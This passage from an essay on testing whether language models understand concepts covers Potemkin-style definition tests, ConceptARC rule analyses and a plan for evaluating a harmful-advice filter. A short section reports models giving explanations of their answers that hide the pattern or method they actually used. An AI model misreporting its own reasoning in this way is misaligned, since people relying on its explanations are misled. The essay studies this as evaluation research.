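| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
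| All models | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rates they published so that guessing would score 1. Their overall rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples, rather than 55%.

They also tested whether the models were consistently wrong or contradicted themselves. They asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to judge which it was. GPT-4o's judgement contradicted its first answer in 32 per cent of cases, compared with 1.5 per cent for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A low figure doesn't show that a model is right, since it may make the same mistake twice.

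### When a few questions are enough

Examiners never ask a student about every possible case. Mancoridis and colleagues explain why a short exam can still work. They use a function *f* that marks each possible statement or example as valid or invalid. Let *f*\* be the correct function, and *F*ₕ the set of functions that people follow, including their misunderstandings. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if anyone who follows a function in *F*ₕ and answers all of *S* correctly must be following *f*\*, and no smaller part of *S* is enough to guarantee this.

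Suppose, for example, that people misunderstand "prime" in only three ways. Some count 1 as prime but are otherwise right, some leave out 2 but are otherwise right, and some accept 2 and every odd number above 1. Asking about 1 exposes the first mistake, asking about 2 the second, and asking about 9 the third. These three questions are then a keystone, and anyone who answers all three correctly understands primes.

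But a machine might follow a rule that no person would, such as "above 1 and not a multiple of 3". It would correctly reject 1 and 9 and accept 2 as prime, but it would also accept 4 and reject 3. So its three correct answers would tell us much less than a person's. A correct definition may also tell us less when it comes from a machine. A person who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, which is why teachers ask for definitions, but a model might not have learned the two skills together.

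Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that an exam designed for people is a valid test of language models if the models' possible misunderstandings are the same as people's. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. A model may misunderstand primes in ways people don't, and an exam on whether 1, 2 and 9 are prime will still work if each of those misunderstandings leads to a mistake about at least one of the three numbers. Testers could therefore design better exams by studying how models go wrong, but they would have to keep checking because a new model may go wrong in new ways.

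*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, objects that the argument is wrong even about people, since students memorise definitions and standard problems and pass exams without understanding much. This is a good objection to treating one correct definition as enough to show understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated it. In a further analysis, they required a model to classify some examples correctly as well as define the concept, and found that this made its later answers only slightly more reliable.

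They also didn't give the same tasks to people, which is another weakness. They argue, with examples, that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the models' mistakes. This is convincing for some concepts but less so for the sunk cost fallacy, where the cases came from Reddit messages and behavioural scientists gave the right answers. Without human scores, nobody can tell how much of the 27.5 per cent is peculiar to machines.

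Failing to produce an example can also have causes other than a poor grasp of the concept. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then said that they didn't fit. Mancoridis and colleagues think no person would give this combination of answers, but an unskilled poet in a hurry might well do so. We would say that he knew what a rhyme was but couldn't find one.

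Despite these objections, the study shows that a correct definition from one of these models was weak evidence that it would apply the concept correctly. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current models.

### Correct answers and unintended rules

A model can also succeed by applying a rule other than the one the tester had in mind. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested for this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. They gave the puzzles to three models, either as images or as text with a digit for each colour, and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. They then classified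 each rule by hand as the intended one, an unintended one that also fitted the examples, or one that didn't fit them.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by the digit representing their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples, although the puzzle's designers had assigned the digits arbitrarily.

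The table gives the results with a medium amount of reasoning and access to Python. The last three columns are shares of the correct grids.

| Solver | Format | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Rule that didn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| o3 | images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
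| Gemini 2.5 Pro | images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% |
| People | images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

On text puzzles, o3 did slightly better than people, but about 27 per cent of its correct grids came with a rule that was unintended or didn't fit, compared with about 7 per cent for people. The researchers couldn't classify another 19 per cent of the people's rules. The model gave both a correct grid and the intended rule on 55 per cent of the text puzzles. People did so on between 54 and 68 per cent, depending on how many of their unclassified rules were the intended ones.

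When the puzzles were shown as images, the models' accuracy underestimated how often they had found the intended rule. Gemini stated the rule for 23.5 per cent of the puzzles but produced a correct grid for only 5.8 per cent. For o3 the figures were 40.0 and 29.2 per cent, and for Claude 14.4 and 6.9 per cent. The models often misread the size of a grid or the position of an object, so they could find a rule and still fail to apply it correctly.

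One objection is that people saw colours, while the models' text puzzles contained digits, which have an order. A person who saw only the digits might have used that order too. Beger and colleagues agree that nobody has tested this. They reply that models worked with the same text format on ARC-AGI-1, the older and generally harder set of puzzles that inspired ConceptARC, and that high scores there led to claims of humanlike abstraction, an inference they dispute. An unintended rule fits the examples as well as "grue" fits the emeralds examined so far, so it is not a mistake in itself. It matters if someone expects the model to do as people do when the puzzle changes.

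Sometimes more puzzles of the same kind would not have revealed the difference between the intended rule and the one Claude used. One puzzle asked for the shape at the bottom of a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This worked for the examples and all their test grids because covered shapes have pieces missing. A minimal pair, such as the same pile redrawn with a sparse shape on top, would have separated the two rules.

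### Newer models

Scores on such puzzles have risen sharply. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that in an earlier study, GPT-4 scored 25 per cent on ConceptARC and people scored 91 per cent. The 73 per cent in the table counts only people's first attempts. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) reports that recent reasoning models have come close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-1.

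Newer studies test whether models that solve a puzzle can use its rule elsewhere. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used a program they wrote to generate 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. They tested only models with public weights. The best model got 63 per cent of the test grids right, but no model got all ten right on even 24 per cent of the puzzles. If a model had an independent 63 per cent chance of getting each grid right, it would get all ten right only about 1 per cent of the time. So the models seem to find a reliable rule for some puzzles but not for others.

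Mondorf and colleagues also looked at how the models represented the puzzles internally. Representations of puzzles that involved the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, were close together even when the puzzles belonged to different concepts. Those of puzzles about "inside and outside" did not form a comparable group.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell adapted the design of the Potemkin study to the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. They tested more recent models, three of them proprietary (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) and two with public weights (Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5), but did not reuse the original 32 concepts. For each puzzle, a model had to write a program that carried out the rule, judge whether five pairs of grids followed it, make a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work back from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. Other programs checked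 the answers.

The models produced the correct grid for 63 to 89 per cent of the puzzles, but passed all five further tests for only 21 to 58 per cent. Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests on the same puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed each test for 76 to 88 per cent of the puzzles. If its failures on different tests had been unrelated, it would have passed all five for 40 per cent of the puzzles. It passed all five for 58 per cent because it tended to fail several tests on the same puzzles. On 50 puzzles that the researchers wrote themselves, the models got 17 to 64 per cent of the grids right and passed all five tests for at most 8 per cent.

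The models had particular trouble detecting near misses. On the new puzzles, they accepted between 47 and 71 per cent of the wrong answers that came from people, which were either real mistakes or designed to be plausible. They were much better at rejecting most of the wrong answers that came from programs. A tester who uses only crude wrong answers may therefore overestimate how well a model knows a rule.

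Beger, Yi and Mitchell say that models "frequently contradict" rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer to another test was wrong, the program and the answer agreed in only 21 per cent of cases on the older puzzles. But a program that is right about a puzzle's own examples can agree with a wrong answer only if it is wrong about other cases, so low agreement is to be expected. It is more informative to look at how often a model with a correct program gave a wrong answer. From the numbers of cases they report, this happened for about 3 per cent of the pairs that GPT-5.4 judged and 17 per cent of those that MiniMax judged, with the other models in between. When models had to make a new pair, it happened in 7 to 22 per cent of cases. The models did sometimes fail to follow the rules they had written, but on familiar puzzles the best models usually followed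 them.

Asking in different ways finds failures that repetition misses. Beger, Yi and Mitchell retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. Five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, compared with 20.2 per cent for five rounds of a single test. The difference is modest and comes from one model, but varying the tests doesn't require running more of them.

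### Whether the stated rule is the rule used

A system may state one rule and use another. Beger and colleagues compared the rules the models stated with the grids they produced, and found that they matched in 92 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the model and format. That is reassuring, but many different rules fit any one grid, so a match shows only that the stated rule could have produced the grid.

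In some clear cases, models have explained their own answers wrongly. Claude 3.5 Haiku explained a sum by describing the school method of carrying the one, though it had added the numbers in another way. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even where it was wrong, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons instead.

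People can also be wrong about why they made a choice. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They strongly favoured the pair on the right but explained their choice by its quality, and nearly all denied that position could have affected them. An explanation therefore needs checking, whether it comes from a person or a learned system.

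A system's stated rule is best treated as a prediction of its verdicts. The tester asks for the rule in one conversation and for verdicts in others, so that the system isn't simply following a rule it has just written. Then someone who hasn't seen the verdicts applies the stated rule to the same cases. The most useful cases are those where the stated rule and its likely alternatives give different answers. For example, a system that states the full rule for leap years but only checks divisibility by 4 will wrongly call 2100 a leap year.

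If the verdicts keep matching the stated rule on such cases, the rule is a good guide to what the system will do, whether or not it describes the system's internal steps. That may be enough for someone who only has to rely on the verdicts. But matching verdicts don't show which of two coextensive rules the system uses. If a model's stated rule is to count corners but it actually counts sides, it will pass every test of this kind, and only an inspection of its internals could reveal the difference.

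### Moral competence

The same problem affects tests of moral judgement. In "A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models" (2026), Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish moral performance (producing morally appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them based on morally relevant considerations). They argue that competence matters for predicting what a model will do next and for deciding how far the public should trust it.

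They describe three difficulties. A model may imitate moral reasoning from its training data, which they call the "facsimile problem". Moral decisions also depend on many considerations, and a small change in context can alter which of them matter. Finally, people in different cultures disagree about what is appropriate, so a model with users around the world can't be marked against a single list of answers.

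To deal with imitation, Haas and colleagues recommend unusual cases that resemble a familiar moral problem but differ from it in an important way. One example is a man who donates sperm to his son so that the son can have a child. A model might sensibly raise the family's unusual relationships, but it shouldn't object that this is incest, which the case resembles only on the surface. This applies the idea behind minimal pairs to reasons as well as verdicts.

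The paper is a proposal and doesn't show that any current model has or lacks moral competence. Applying its distinction also requires a view about which considerations are morally relevant, and people may disagree about that as much as about the answers. Where they agree, though, a tester can check one consideration without a complete theory of morality.

### A plan for testing "harmful advice"

Suppose a company runs a household-advice service and wants a language model to flag harmful advice before users see it. There is no widely accepted definition of "harmful advice", but the company can still test the model if it first specifies which range of cases it cares about, such as messages in English to adults about their homes.

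It starts with cases. Five people independently label a random sample of real messages as harmful or not, without a definition. Messages on which they all agree count as clear cases, and the company sets the others aside as disputed. It then looks for conditions that the clear cases of harmful advice share, and revises its conditions and labels together, as Goodman and Rawls recommended. It might arrive at three candidates:

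| Condition | Message that meets it | Message that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It recommends an action | "Bring the charcoal barbecue indoors to warm the room." | "Last winter a family brought a charcoal barbecue indoors to warm the room." |
| The action is seriously dangerous | "Bring the charcoal barbecue indoors to warm the room." | "Bring the electric heater indoors to warm the room." |
| Someone at risk has not knowingly accepted the danger | "The roof may give way, but take your friend up for the view without telling her." | "The roof may give way, but take your friend up for the view if she knows that and wants to go." |

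The company doesn't need a full definition to use a pair like this. If it is confident that a message must recommend something to count as harmful advice, the model shouldn't flag a plain news report, whatever the other conditions are. The danger condition is about as certain. The consent condition is doubtful, since many people would call it harmful to send a willing friend onto a rotten roof. The company should report the results for that condition separately and not count them as errors until it has decided whether consent matters.

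Some failures will occur because the model lacks a relevant fact. A model that doesn't flag the message about the barbecue may not have learned that burning charcoal gives off carbon monoxide. The tester can add a sentence stating this to both messages. If the model then flags the right one, it was using the condition but lacked the information. It is still a poor filter, but it needs a different remedy from a model that wasn't using the condition.

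The tester also has to check that other features make no difference. The model should still flag the barbecue advice when it is polite, badly spelled or full of reassuring medical terms. It should not flag harmless messages that contain alarming words, such as "how to kill the moss on your patio".

Some conditions can't be varied alone. A report that gives exact instructions for something dangerous may work as a recommendation, so removing "you should" may change little. The likelihood and severity of an injury are also hard to treat as separate requirements, because people accept a small chance of a bruise but not the same chance of death. Pairs like these will often end up among the disputed cases.

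The number of cases the company needs depends on how sure it wants to be. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 299 random cases, the company can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 per cent. But if only one message in a hundred is harmful, a model that never flags anything has an error rate of 1 per cent. The company should therefore test 299 harmful and 299 harmless messages separately. It might also want to be 95 per cent confident that the model fails fewer than 5 per cent of the pairs for all three conditions at once. That takes 80 pairs per condition, chosen at random from a larger stock, with no failures.

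Finally, the tester asks the model to state its own conditions for applying the concept and compares them with its verdicts. A poor answer alone shouldn't disqualify a model that sorts the messages well, because the five people who labelled them couldn't give a definition either. If the model states good conditions but its verdicts don't match them, anyone who planned to rely on its explanations has reason to doubt them.

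If a model passes, the company may trust it to filter clear cases of the kind it was tested on, as long as the messages keep coming from similar users on similar subjects. The company can check this by labelling a fresh sample every month. It also has evidence that the model's verdicts depend on recommendation and danger rather than on alarming words, but no such evidence about conditions that nobody thought to vary. A person must still decide disputed messages, and if these make up a fifth of the total, the measured error rate does not cover that fifth.

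The test also measures only whether the model recognises harmful advice. A model that flags the barbecue message in someone else's reply may still suggest the same thing when a user writes that the heating has failed. If the company wants the model to give advice as well as filter it, people have to read a sample of the model's own answers.
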